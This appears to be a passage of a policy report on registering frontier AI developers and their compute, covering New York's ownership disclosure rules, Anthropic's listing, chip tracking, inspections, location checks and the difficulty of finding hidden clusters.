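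Counting miners also gives a hobbyist with a few machines the same weight as a company with thousands. Figures from Kazakhstan avoid this problem because they measure electricity use. In November 2021 Reuters reported an official estimate that unregistered miners there were using up to 1,200 megawatts, compared with 600 for registered miners. On that estimate, the register covered as little as a third of the power used for mining. The registered share may have been higher, because Kazakhstan was short of electricity at the time and officials had some reason to blame unregistered miners.

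The Russian official called miners "grey" if they pay for their electricity but don't register. The power company knows who these miners are because it bills them. The tax service compares the register of miners with a separate register of firms that host mining equipment, and with miners' monthly reports. This can expose a registered miner who reports too little, but it misses anyone who appears in none of the three files. In July 2025 the energy and digital ministries and the tax service compiled their own register of mining equipment and sent it to the regions with the most mining, according to The Block's *Russia rolls out crypto mining equipment registry amid crackdown on illegal miners* (2025).

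The March bill from Russia's justice ministry would also make unregistered mining a crime if it earned more than 3.5 million roubles or caused damage on that scale, with up to five years in prison for the largest cases. One lawyer told Vedomosti that the threat would encourage miners to register. Another, Alexei Nikitin, expected the opposite, arguing that most miners hide to get cheap electricity and that those who steal power will still be better off staying illegal. In terms of the formula, a miner who registered would lose the stolen power, which may well be worth more than the expected penalty.

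The register has since shrunk. In the first nine months of 2026 the tax service removed 375 miners, about 65% of them at their own request, according to RB.RU's *Рынок майнинга в России начал охлаждаться* (2026). The article attributes this to mining becoming less profitable. Some of those who left may have kept mining unregistered, and the register can't show how many.

These rates are probably too pessimistic for AI. A few mining machines fit in a garage, while the hypothetical cluster of 30,000 chips uses 30 megawatts, more than 3,000 times Russia's limit for unregistered individuals. AI developers also need customers and investors, which makes operating in secret much less attractive. But miners have stayed off the register while openly paying their electricity bills, and a host with a large AI cluster could do the same.

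### Foreign investments that nobody notified

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign investments in American businesses for risks to national security. The companies involved are more like AI developers, since the deals are often large and the buyers usually have lawyers. Notification is voluntary for most deals but compulsory for some, including certain investments in sensitive technology.

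The committee has staff who look for deals that nobody notified. Its annual reports to Congress for 2020 to 2023 show that staff put forward 396 such deals for closer consideration and that the committee requested a filing in 49 cases, about one in eight. In 2023, staff put forward 60 deals and the committee requested 13 filings, while companies submitted 342 notices and short declarations.

The figures show that large, well-advised companies don't notify some deals that the government would have wanted to see, and that a search team can find some of them. They don't measure how many companies broke the rules, because most of the 396 deals probably didn't have to be notified. Nobody knows how many relevant deals the staff never found, and the number put forward depends on how hard they look.

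One of these cases involved computing hardware. In 2022 MineOne, a company with majority Chinese ownership, bought land within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming and installed cryptocurrency mining machines there. The committee learned of the purchase through a tip from the public. President Biden ordered the company to sell the land in May 2024, almost two years after the purchase. A frontier training run takes perhaps three months, so if an AI register relied on tips, the officials running it could easily learn of a run only after it had finished.

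CFIUS also gives companies an incentive to file that AI registers do not. Once the committee clears a deal, that deal is normally safe from later review, but the committee can review a deal that nobody notified and force a sale years later. New York gives registered developers no similar protection. It could, for instance, agree not to fine a company that files late but before anyone has contacted it. The state would lose very little by doing this, and it would help most with companies that had not known about the rule.

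### The objection that only well-meaning companies register

If filing depends on a company's willingness, a register may list the companies that a government least needs to worry about. Hadfield and colleagues largely concede this, since they expect most or all of those who comply to mean no harm. They reply that evaders then stand out, and that their failure to file gives the police a reason to look at them.

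A company's absence from the register is more suspicious when most harmless companies have filed. For example, 20 companies might be above the threshold, two of which have something to hide and stay off the register. If 17 of the other 18 file, three companies are missing, and an investigator who picked one of them at random would have a 67% chance of picking one with something to hide. If only nine of the 18 file, 11 are missing and the chance falls to 18%. By getting more harmless companies to file, reminders and easy forms also help investigators find the companies that are hiding something.

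Even then, the investigator needs another source for the 20 names. And a company with bad intentions might register, since filing could be an easy way to look respectable.

The objection also assumes that the danger comes mainly from companies that hide, but much of the concern about frontier models is about accidents and theft, which can happen to well-intentioned developers. A register of cooperative companies is very useful to a government that wants to know whose model is involved in an incident or whom to warn about a security flaw.

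### Requiring customers to check

The other reply is to make an unregistered model hard to sell. McKernon and colleagues would rely mainly on this and treat fines on developers as a backup. Their scheme would work as follows:

1. The authority gives each registered model a number and puts it in a database that anyone can search.
2. It issues the developer with a digital certificate and a logo to show to customers.
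3. Anyone who uses a model above the threshold has to check that it is registered.
4. Those who don't check face fines, which for large organisations depend on turnover.

The duty on customers could begin six to 12 months after the register opens, to give them time to learn about it. McKernon and colleagues compare the scheme to banks' identity checks and to the requirement that American pharmacies verify that a prescription for a controlled drug comes from a licensed practitioner. They also mention E-Verify, the US system for checking whether a worker may be employed. E-Verify is a weaker precedent because federal law makes it voluntary for most private employers.

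They expect the scheme to work best between businesses, since prosecuting every member of the public who uses a chatbot would waste money. A phone maker or search company that builds a model into its product has lawyers who can ask for the registration number, and it could lose a lot if the model is illegal.

An unregistered developer could lose far more in sales than it would pay under New York's fine. Suppose a developer earns $500 million a year, 60% of it from businesses, and loses a quarter of that 60% because customers leave over its failure to register. It would lose $75 million a year, about 200 times the annual fine. The state would also need fewer inspectors, because every large customer would do some of the checking.

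A customer who finds no entry for a model, however, can't easily tell whether the developer has broken the law or the model is below the threshold. McKernon and colleagues suggest that developers would give their large clients a contractual guarantee that the model is registered or demonstrably doesn't have to be. This would be a private version of the declaration of non-coverage. A customer could sue a developer that lied in it, and might act faster than a government office. But customers can't see the training run any better than a regulator can, so most lies would probably go unnoticed.

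The scheme is also harder to apply to models that anyone can download. Such a model may have no seller to give a guarantee, and thousands of small firms may run it on their own machines. The authority could still fine a large firm for using an unregistered model, but it would learn little about the small users.

A model that its developer uses only internally has no customers. A similar duty on suppliers would cover part of this gap, since a company that trains in secret still has to buy or rent chips. Chip sellers and cloud companies could ask for a registration number before they fill a very large order. The duty would come too late for chips that companies already own.

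## Finding out who owns and controls a developer or a cluster

A company can register on time and still leave the authority unsure who owns or controls it. New York will require large frontier developers to name their larger owners, but a private company will have to name far more than a listed one. Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026, six weeks before the law takes effect.

### Ownership and control

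The legal owner of a share is the holder named in the company's books, which may be another company, a bank or a trustee. The beneficial owner, at the end of the chain of ownership, must be a human being, not a company or a computer program, according to *Predictions and facts* by Open Ownership, a non-profit that helps governments build ownership registers. Open Ownership adds that most legal definitions of beneficial ownership also include control. Someone can control a company while owning little of it, for example through shares with extra votes or a right to choose the directors.

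One party can also own chips that another controls. A long lease may give a tenant exclusive use of a cluster for most of the cluster's working life. With reserved cloud capacity, the provider sets aside chips for one customer for an agreed period. In both cases, the customer decides what the chips compute without owning them.

Anthropic has agreed to spend roughly $895.4 billion, almost entirely on buying or leasing computing power and the infrastructure for it, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Only $69.8 billion of that, or 8%, falls due within 12 months. A register of compute owners would list Anthropic as the owner of the chips it buys outright and other companies as the owners of the chips it leases.

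### Whom a developer has to name in New York

Section 1428, in the text that the New York State Senate publishes, has one rule for private companies and another for listed ones:

- If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the developer must name everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did so in the past five years.
- If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it must name only those who beneficially own 50% or more when it registers.

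It is reasonable to ask listed companies for less ownership information, because their shares change hands all day and securities law already makes them publish a lot about their large shareholders. But 50% is a very high threshold. Three investors with 30% each would own 90% of a listed developer, and none of them would appear in the state's file.

Many AI laboratories are private subsidiaries of listed groups, and these seem to meet both tests. Suppose a listed company owns 80% of a laboratory and an investment fund owns the other 20%. The laboratory has to name both owners under the rule for private companies, but only the parent under the rule for companies with a listed parent. Read literally, the section requires both lists, so the laboratory has to name the fund. The legislature may have meant to spare listed groups the longer list, but it didn't include an exception for them.

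The section's wording is also "persons or entities", so a developer can apparently name a holding company, which can't be a beneficial owner under Open Ownership's definition.

### What Anthropic's listing takes off the file

Amazon holds 14.7% of Anthropic after the listing and Google holds 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. The bankruptcy estate of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold a stake of roughly 8% in 2024, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. If Anthropic were private, it would have to name Amazon and Google, and the five-year rule would require it to name the FTX estate too. As a listed company, it doesn't have to name any of them.

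The founders are harder to classify. The seven together own about 10% of the company, as Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports, which is less than 2% each. But they also control Founder LLC, which has a single special share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

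Whether Anthropic has to name Founder LLC depends on what a 50% "interest" means, and section 1428 doesn't define the word. If it means a share of the votes, Founder LLC is just over the threshold. If it means a share of the company's value, nobody is over it and Anthropic can file an empty list. US securities law supports the first reading, since it treats anyone with the power to vote a share as a beneficial owner of it, but the ordinary meaning of owning half a company supports the second.

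Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust owns no part of the company but elects four of its seven directors. Its trustees are supposed to make sure that the company considers more than its shareholders' profits. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

The table uses the stakes after the listing and compares what New York's file would show under each rule.

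| Holder | Share of the company | Power | Named if private | Named if listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7% | No votes | Yes | No |
| Google | 13.7% | No votes | Yes | No |
| FTX estate | None since 2024 | None | Yes, for five years | No |
| Founders | About 10% together | 50.1% of votes through Founder LLC | Possibly, as a group | Only if votes count |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four of seven directors | Probably not | Probably not |

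The founders might count as a group because the RAISE Act's definition of a person includes people acting in concert, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

Officials lose little for now, because Anthropic's prospectus describes the current holders. They may lose more later, because the federal rules that make shareholders report stakes above 5% cover voting shares, and Amazon's and Google's shares are non-voting. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.8% if it converted all of them into shares. A register that counts only existing shares would not show that potential stake.

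Google's and Meta's shares have traded for years, so Khaleej Times is right to call Anthropic the first publicly traded frontier AI company only if the term is limited to companies whose main business is AI models. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) notes that SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, listed in June. OpenAI is reportedly considering a listing in 2027. If it goes ahead, few of the best-known American developers will still have to name their 5% holders, unless the literal reading is right and private subsidiaries must name theirs.

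### Holdings through other companies

An investor often owns part of a developer through another company. The usual way to measure such a stake is to multiply the percentages along the chain. Someone who owns 30% of a firm that holds 40% of a private developer has 12% of the developer (0.30 × 0.40), which is above New York's 5% threshold, while a 20% stake in a firm that holds 20% comes to only 4%.

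Britain's ownership register uses a different method. If a person has a majority stake in a firm, the register treats everything that the firm holds as that person's. If the person has a minority stake, none of it counts. The two methods can give opposite answers:

| Chain | Multiplying | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of a firm that holds 40% | 12%, reportable | 0%, not reportable |
| 20% of a firm that holds 20% | 4%, not reportable | 0%, not reportable |
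| 60% of a firm that holds 8% | 4.8%, not reportable | 8%, reportable |

In all three cases the developer still has to name the firm in the middle, which holds more than 5% directly. The method determines whether the person behind that firm also appears in the file.

Section 1428 doesn't mention indirect holdings. The word "beneficially" suggests that they count, since it would add little if the legislature had meant only the owners named in the share register. But the section doesn't say how to calculate them. The act's definition of an affiliate expressly covers control through intermediaries, so the drafters knew how to write such a rule. The compliance guide in National Law Review reports the Department of Financial Services' guidance on deadlines and the portal but gives no method for indirect holdings either, so it is unclear how the department will treat them.

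Multiplying stakes along an ownership chain can miss a person who controls the developer, and this matters more with a 50% threshold than with a 5% one. A person with 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of a listed developer can probably outvote everyone else at both levels. But the product is only 36%, so the developer wouldn't have to name that person under a 50% threshold.

DIGIT could settle this without a new law by asking for a chart of every company between the developer and the people at the top, with the percentage of shares and votes held at each link. Officials could then apply either method themselves. A developer with $500 million in revenue almost certainly has such a chart already, since its banks and investors will have asked for one.

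### Who controls the 30,000 chips

Suppose that, in the running example, one investor owns 60% of the holding company, which owns all of the subsidiary. The subsidiary has leased the chips to the cloud company for four years, and the cloud company has reserved all of them for the developer for six months.

| Party | Ownership of the chips | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | Beneficial owner | Who runs the subsidiary |
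| Subsidiary | Legal owner | Who gets the chips after four years |
| Cloud company | None | Who gets them after six months, and whether to cut off a customer |
| Developer | None | What the chips compute for the next six months |
| Host | None | Whether the building has power |

Who the register should record depends on what the government wants to know. If it is worried that a foreign state is quietly buying compute, it needs the investor's name. If it wants to know who could be training a frontier model, it needs the developer's. In an emergency, officials would do better to call the cloud company or the host, since either could stop a training run within minutes. The investor might need a board meeting before acting, and the lease might not allow it to intervene at all.

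A register could therefore record control as well as ownership, but it would need a rule for which rentals to include. Counting only leases of a year or more would leave out this developer, which needs only 96 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. A better rule would count chip-hours, as Egan and Heim proposed for customer checks, because the total is about the same whether the developer rents 30,000 chips for 96 days or 8,000 for a year.

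Ownership can also affect how far an authority should trust what a supplier tells it. Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic with computing power and own shares in it. Asianet Newsable calculates that each $1 move in Anthropic's share price is worth about $1.9 billion to Amazon. A supplier that owns shares in its customer might hesitate to report something that would hurt that customer. The incentive is probably modest, since the stake is only about 5% of Amazon's market value and Amazon would risk penalties. But the authority can't weigh this incentive unless it knows about the stake, which New York's file no longer has to include.

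The name on an invoice can also be misleading. In November 2025, US prosecutors in Florida charged four people over exports of Nvidia chips to China. The buyer on paper was Janford Realtor, a company that prosecutors said had never dealt in property. An authority that copied the buyer's name from the seller's books would have recorded the sale correctly but would not have known who was using the chips.

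### What ownership registers have achieved

Since 2016, most British companies have had to name their "people with significant control" on a public register. The term covers anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes, anyone who can appoint a majority of the board, and anyone else with significant influence or control.

Applied to Anthropic's structure, this test would pick out the founders as a group and the trustees, and leave out Amazon and Google. New York's 5% test would do almost the reverse. Neither gives a full picture, and a form that asked about both would take only slightly longer to fill in. (Britain exempts companies on major stock exchanges too, so a listing removes names there as well.)

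For years the registry, Companies House, accepted what companies sent without checking it. *The Companies We Keep* (2018), an analysis of the register by the campaign group Global Witness, found that more than 10,000 companies had named a foreign company as their controller, which the rules allow only in limited cases. About 4,000 of the people on the register were under two years old, and 328 companies appeared to control themselves through a circle of other companies.

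The register has roughly four million companies, so these are small shares, but they include only errors that a computer can find in the register itself. If a company names a real adult who is standing in for the owner, the entry looks normal. So the study shows that Companies House wasn't checking its entries, but not how many were wrong.

Britain has required new company directors and controllers to verify their identity since 18 November 2025, and existing ones had to do so over the following year. Companies House expected the requirement to cover six to seven million people. The transition has only just ended, so it is too early to judge how much more accurate the register has become.

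The checks should remove the infants and invented names from the register, but they will do much less about stand-ins, who can show a genuine passport. Open Ownership recommends that registries verify both who a person is and whether that person is the beneficial owner. It also warns that generative AI makes documents much easier to forge and might defeat facial recognition. Registries could have outside agents check documents in person, but this costs more.

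If a register covered only a few dozen AI developers, officials could check who controls each one by reading its shareholder agreements and asking who appointed each director. This would be impossible for a register of four million companies.

The United States has moved away from collecting ownership information. Its Corporate Transparency Act, in force from 2024, originally applied to an estimated 32 million companies. In March 2025 the Treasury narrowed it to foreign companies registered to do business in the country, as Cogency Global's *New York’s LLC Transparency Act* describes. Even the original version would have done little to help list developers, because it exempted companies with more than 20 full-time American employees and over $5 million in revenue. It might have covered a small company that existed only to own chips, unless an exempt company wholly owned it.

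New York has its own ownership-reporting law for limited liability companies, a common legal form for such small firms. The law uses the federal definitions, so its scope narrowed when the federal law's did. The state legislature passed a bill to give it separate definitions, but Governor Hochul vetoed the bill in December 2025. The law now covers only companies formed abroad. If the subsidiary with the 30,000 chips is a Delaware company, it doesn't have to report its owners under either law.

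The state law offers DIGIT two lessons. First, a foreign company that considers itself exempt has to say so under penalty of perjury and give the facts on which it relies. New York therefore already uses declarations of non-coverage, which its AI register lacks. Second, when Cogency Global wrote its guide, the state had no online filing system and was accepting owners' birth dates and passport numbers by unencrypted email. An AI register needs secure filing from the start, because its contents would interest foreign spies.

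The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, has faced the same choice as the designers of AI registers. Its older rules let countries rely on a company register, on the companies themselves or on existing information, such as what banks know about their customers. Under the tighter rules it adopted in 2022, companies must hold details of their own beneficial owners, and a public body must either keep a register or have an equally efficient way to get the information. Countries are also supposed to supplement this with existing records.

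That combination would suit AI developers well, because banks, investors and securities regulators already know a lot about them. It is less certain to work for a small private company that owns a cluster. The company may have no outside investors and only one bank, which may know only what the company chose to tell it.

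## Looking for compute that is on no register

An official can visit every cluster on a register, find every entry correct, and still know nothing about the clusters that are missing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, keep these two tasks apart. They were writing about treaties between states, but their questions suit a national register too:

- Do owners use their declared compute in the way they say?
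- Have they declared everything that happens in the data centres officials know about?
- Does anyone have a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips?

In the running example of 30,000 chips, if the subsidiary registers its cluster and the developer registers itself, officials only have to check two forms. If only the subsidiary registers, officials know which building houses the chips but can't explain 96 days of computing there. If neither registers, officials have no address to visit.

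Arithmetic can help inspectors check for unexplained work in a known building. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre's owner logs what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. The 30,000 chips have about 263 million chip-hours in a year. Suppose the owner can account for 200 million, leaving 63 million. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes 69 million chip-hours at 40% of peak speed, which wouldn't fit, but 56 million at 50%, which would. The inspector therefore has to assume the best efficiency a developer could plausibly reach. If that is 50%, the owner has to account for more than 207 million chip-hours.

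That sum starts from a known number of chips. For hidden sites, officials have to estimate the total.

### Estimating what two lists both miss

Biologists estimate the fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch carry a mark. Officials can do the same with two independent lists of data centres. Suppose 40 sites have notified, officials find 50 in permits and other records, and 25 are on both lists. Half of the sites in the records have notified. If the same is true of sites in general, the 40 that notified are half of the total:

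40 × 50 / 25 = 80

The two lists together contain 40 + 50 − 25 = 65 different sites, so about 15 are on neither.

With lists this short, chance alone makes the total uncertain. The usual 95% range is roughly 67 to 92, so between two and 27 sites could be missing. Clerical mistakes also affect the estimate, which rises to 100 if officials overlook five of the 25 matches because the names are spelled differently.

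Deliberate concealment is a more serious problem, because the formula assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a site's chance of being on the other. An owner who avoids the regulator will probably also try to stay out of public records. The table shows 100 sites, half of which belong to secretive owners.

| Owners | Sites | Notified | Found in records | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
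| Open | 50 | 35 | 40 | 28 |
| Secretive | 50 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 50 | 29 |

The lists are as long as before, but they now share 29 sites, so the estimate is 40 × 50 / 29, or about 69. Officials know of 61 sites and would conclude that eight are missing, when 39 are. Owners who avoid both lists don't affect the estimate. Adding 20 of them to the original example would leave it at 80.

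So the method works best where owners fail to file because they don't know about the rule, which may be true of many of the EU's missing data centres. Where owners are hiding, the estimate is closer to a minimum. Officials could improve the estimate by adding a third list that owners can't influence as easily, such as one made from satellite images. They would also need to weight the sites by size, since 15 missing server rooms matter much less than one missing cluster.

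### Physical checks

Physical evidence depends less on what owners choose to record. Some of the checks below track chips that officials already know about, and others can lead officials to a building that nobody has reported.

| Check | What it can detect | Main source of error | Available in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register from the factory | Chips that nobody can account for | Resales, and makers outside the scheme | Only in parts, such as export filings |
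| Inspection | Missing or dummy equipment at a known site | Staged visits | Yes |
| Cryptographic identifier | A fake or swapped chip | Theft of the chip's secret key | Partly, on some existing chips |
| Signal delay | A chip far from its declared location | Network delays and chips that don't reply | In early commercial use |
| Power and heat | A building that uses a lot of electricity | Other industrial and computing sites | Yes, for coarse detection |
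| Insider report | Almost anything, including a hidden site | Few insiders, or loyal ones | Yes, but American rewards for reporting smuggled chips are still only a bill |

### Following chips from the factory

A register that tracks chips from the factory, as Shavit proposed, lets officials look for chips they can't account for instead of searching for secret buildings. They would have relatively few chips to track. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), high-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 (0.00025%) of all chips produced as of 2023.

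Chips become harder to trace after the first sale. Nvidia sells some directly to customers and others through server makers or distributors, who supply many small resellers around the world. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) consider it infeasible to trace every chip through sales paperwork and suggest tracing a random sample. They rate even that as low in effectiveness, because sellers can forge documents or hide behind shell companies.

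BIS also enforces US export controls, so it already has part of a chip register. Its licence applications and export filings list quantities and end users, but they record past shipments rather than the current stock in any building. Foreign data centres that BIS has approved as "validated end users" have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. A general register would have to extend those duties to everyone else and record every resale.

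A chip register would also need the cooperation of every country that makes the chips. An American register of American chips, for example, would not include Huawei's AI accelerators. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall article by a former US congressman, puts Huawei's shipments of these in China at 572,000 in the first half of 2026.

### Inspections and forged identifiers

An inspector can compare the chips in a building with the register. Checking them all would take far too long, but a random sample is enough to catch large losses. If a tenth of the 30,000 chips are missing, an inspector who checks 50 at random has only a 0.5% chance of finding all 50 in place. Smaller losses require a larger sample: if 1% are missing, the inspector has to check about 300 chips to reduce the chance of overlooking the loss to 5%.

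These figures hold only if the inspector can recognise a real chip. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged conspirators replaced the missing servers with non-working replicas that carried manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald still rate inspections as highly effective, but they want inspectors to check the credentials of the company's representatives on arrival against those the company submitted in advance, look for tampered labels and test whether the equipment works.

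The owner can also refuse to cooperate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that Nvidia had investigated its shipments to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, but that Megaspeed had blocked some of its efforts. Nvidia then stopped selling to Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed. The refusal is a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove smuggling.

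BIS has too few staff to visit many sites. Video inspections are cheaper, but a dishonest owner could stage the scene or use AI to generate the footage. Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking owners to send back specific, randomly chosen chips at short notice, which an owner who has sold those chips couldn't do. Nobody uses this method for export controls yet, and honest owners would have to interrupt their work to remove the chips.

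A cryptographic identifier is much harder to forge than a sticker. It works as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip and keeps a matching public key.
2. The inspector sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key.
4. The inspector uses the public key to check the signature.

A recording of an earlier reply won't work because the number changes each time. But if somebody extracts the secret key, another device can give the same answers, and Scher and Thiergart see this as the main security problem for remote checks. Some of the necessary features are common in AI chips because they also protect against hackers. Baker and colleagues still expect a determined state to get round chip-based checks until researchers make substantial progress on security.

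### Measuring where a chip is

The same exchange can show roughly where a chip is. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond the round trip takes. If a trusted server in Frankfurt receives a signed reply after four milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres. Brussels and Zurich are both within that distance, so the test can't always identify the country, let alone the building.

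A slow reply is much less informative, because the chip may be far away or the message may have taken a long route through busy equipment. Repeating the test and using the fastest reply removes some of this noise. The verifier still has to allow for ordinary delays, and a smuggler can exploit that allowance by relaying the messages from another country.

*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes shrinking the allowance by putting a 5G radio in the same package as the chip, so that messages bypass the owner's computer and its unpredictable delays. In simulations, excluding the slowest one in a thousand replies, reply times varied by only 2.6 milliseconds, equivalent to about 260 kilometres of fibre. The system rejected every attempt to relay replies from 300 kilometres away, while ordinary 5G could do so only from 2,000 kilometres. But the simulated network had no other traffic,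 and the radio cannot be added to chips already in use.

Every version of the test measures only chips that reply, so it can't show whether a silent chip is broken, switched off or in another country under a different owner's control. Huang told the senators that chips often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them. Officials would need a rule for how long a chip may be silent before someone goes to look for it.

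On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that the software is free. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says it combines data from the servers with communication delays.

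The software covers more than 100,000 graphics processors so far. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s worldwide in January, so the covered processors are probably less than 2% of the total, even if all of them are Nvidia's newer, faster models. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans physical inspections but hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply.

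Congress may soon make tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Its original text, quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, gave the department 180 days to do so. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package. Congress has passed that package every year for half a century, but it hadn't yet voted on this one.

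The Semiconductor Industry Association calls such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall. Avellar and Grunewald disagree about feasibility and think delay-based checks could start within about a year. Nvidia's product is evidence for their view when customers cooperate, but it is little evidence that the checks would work on customers who try to deceive the system. I haven't seen a field test against such customers.

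The congressman also objects that restrictions push buyers towards Chinese chips. He points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in half a year, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. That growth came before any tracking requirement, so it can't show what tracking would do. Still, each buyer who switched for this reason would take some compute out of an American register's reach.

A chip's location also doesn't identify its user. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes Chinese firms that rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. A location check would correctly place such a chip in Malaysia even if the developer using it worked in Beijing. Congress is considering separate bills on remote access, because only the cloud company's customer records would link the chip to the developer.

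### Power and heat

Electricity use can reveal a site even if its owner never registered a chip. The 30-megawatt building in the running example uses 720,000 kilowatt-hours a day, 200 times the consumption that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports for training BLOOM, an openly released language model. A grid company would certainly notice a customer of that size, and infrared cameras can detect the building's heat.

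But power and heat readings can't distinguish AI training from weather simulation or financial modelling, which may use similar machines in the same way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power-based detection wrongly flags other work as training. Officials could use power and heat to choose which buildings to visit, but they couldn't fairly register an owner on that evidence alone.

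### Reports by insiders

Employees can report what sensors miss, including who owns a cluster and what it is for. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively simple and close to ready, unlike most technical checks. They are less sure how well these methods would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

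A hidden cluster is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. If each of 100 people who know has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With ten people, it is 18%. Both figures are probably too high, because colleagues influence one another and an owner with something to hide will choose discreet staff.

Rewards for whistleblowers may help. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed and sent to the House, would give them 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report.

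The same percentages would be a weaker incentive under New York's register. A year of daily fines for failing to register comes to $365,000, so an employee would receive at most about $110,000. That may be too little for someone risking a career at a frontier laboratory.

### How many chips have left legal channels

It is unclear how many AI chips smugglers have diverted. Huang conceded to the Senate that it happens, "from our customers' customers' customer", but he denied that Nvidia had knowingly taken part. The figures that prosecutors and lawmakers have given are in dollars:

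- The Justice Department charged three people in 2026 over AI chips worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. This is probably the Super Micro case.
- The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who introduced the whistleblower bill, cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each.

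If a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, eight deals of $100 million each would cover about 20,000 chips, and $2 billion would cover about 50,000. The two figures may overlap, so adding them could double-count chips. Both come from allegations and press reports, so they leave out any smuggling that nobody noticed.

Fifty thousand chips would be only about 0.3% of Epoch AI's worldwide total, and a register that missed them could still be more than 99% complete by computing power. But that many chips in one place would be more than enough for the invented developer's training run, so a small percentage of missing compute can still matter.

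### Could a large cluster stay hidden?

Scher and Thiergart expect covert data centres to be hard to detect, and the few firms that make AI chips to be much easier to monitor. The smuggling cases give some support to their view of covert data centres, since they suggest that large quantities of hardware can change hands before investigators find out. But the cases don't show that anybody assembled the chips into one large cluster. Owners can also keep compute off a register by spreading it over sites that are each below the threshold.

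Those who doubt that a cluster could stay hidden point to the building and power supply it needs, and to how much of the world's AI compute Epoch AI has already located from mostly public records. Baker and colleagues are also fairly optimistic that states could eventually rule out hidden data centres by combining several kinds of evidence, including intelligence work and whistleblowers. They treat satellite images as a useful supplement rather than strong evidence.

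Part of the disagreement is about what counts as large. Epoch AI's coverage is weakest below 100 megawatts, but about eight megawatts of H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a year. Its success with the biggest sites is therefore weak evidence that no one could hide a cluster just large enough to pass New York's compute threshold. A rival to the leading laboratories would be much harder to hide, because a single building at the Abilene site uses about 147 megawatts.

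How easily a cluster can be found also depends on who is hiding it. A private company needs permits, a power contract, lenders and staff, any of which could expose the cluster. I doubt that a company could keep a 100-megawatt cluster secret for long in New York or the EU, although it might well pass the building off as an ordinary data centre. A government that controls its own grid and can silence its employees would have a far better chance of keeping one secret, and outsiders would have to rely mainly on chip records and intelligence to find it.

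## Keeping the entries accurate

Suppose the subsidiary in the running example registers its 30,000 chips correctly and sells 10,000 of them a month later. Its entry will then be wrong until it files again or an official notices. New York requires a new filing after any material change, and otherwise every two years. If developers filed only every two years, about a quarter of the entries could easily be out of date at any time.

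### What makes an entry false

| Event | What becomes wrong | Who else knows about it |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of chips | Owner and quantity, in two entries | The other party to the sale |
| Lease or rental | Who controls the chips | The tenant or cloud customer |
| New investor | The list of owners | The investor |
| Merger | Names, owners and group revenue | The other company |
| Upgrade | The cluster's speed | The chip seller |
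| Scrapping, loss or theft | Quantity | Perhaps a recycler or an insurer |
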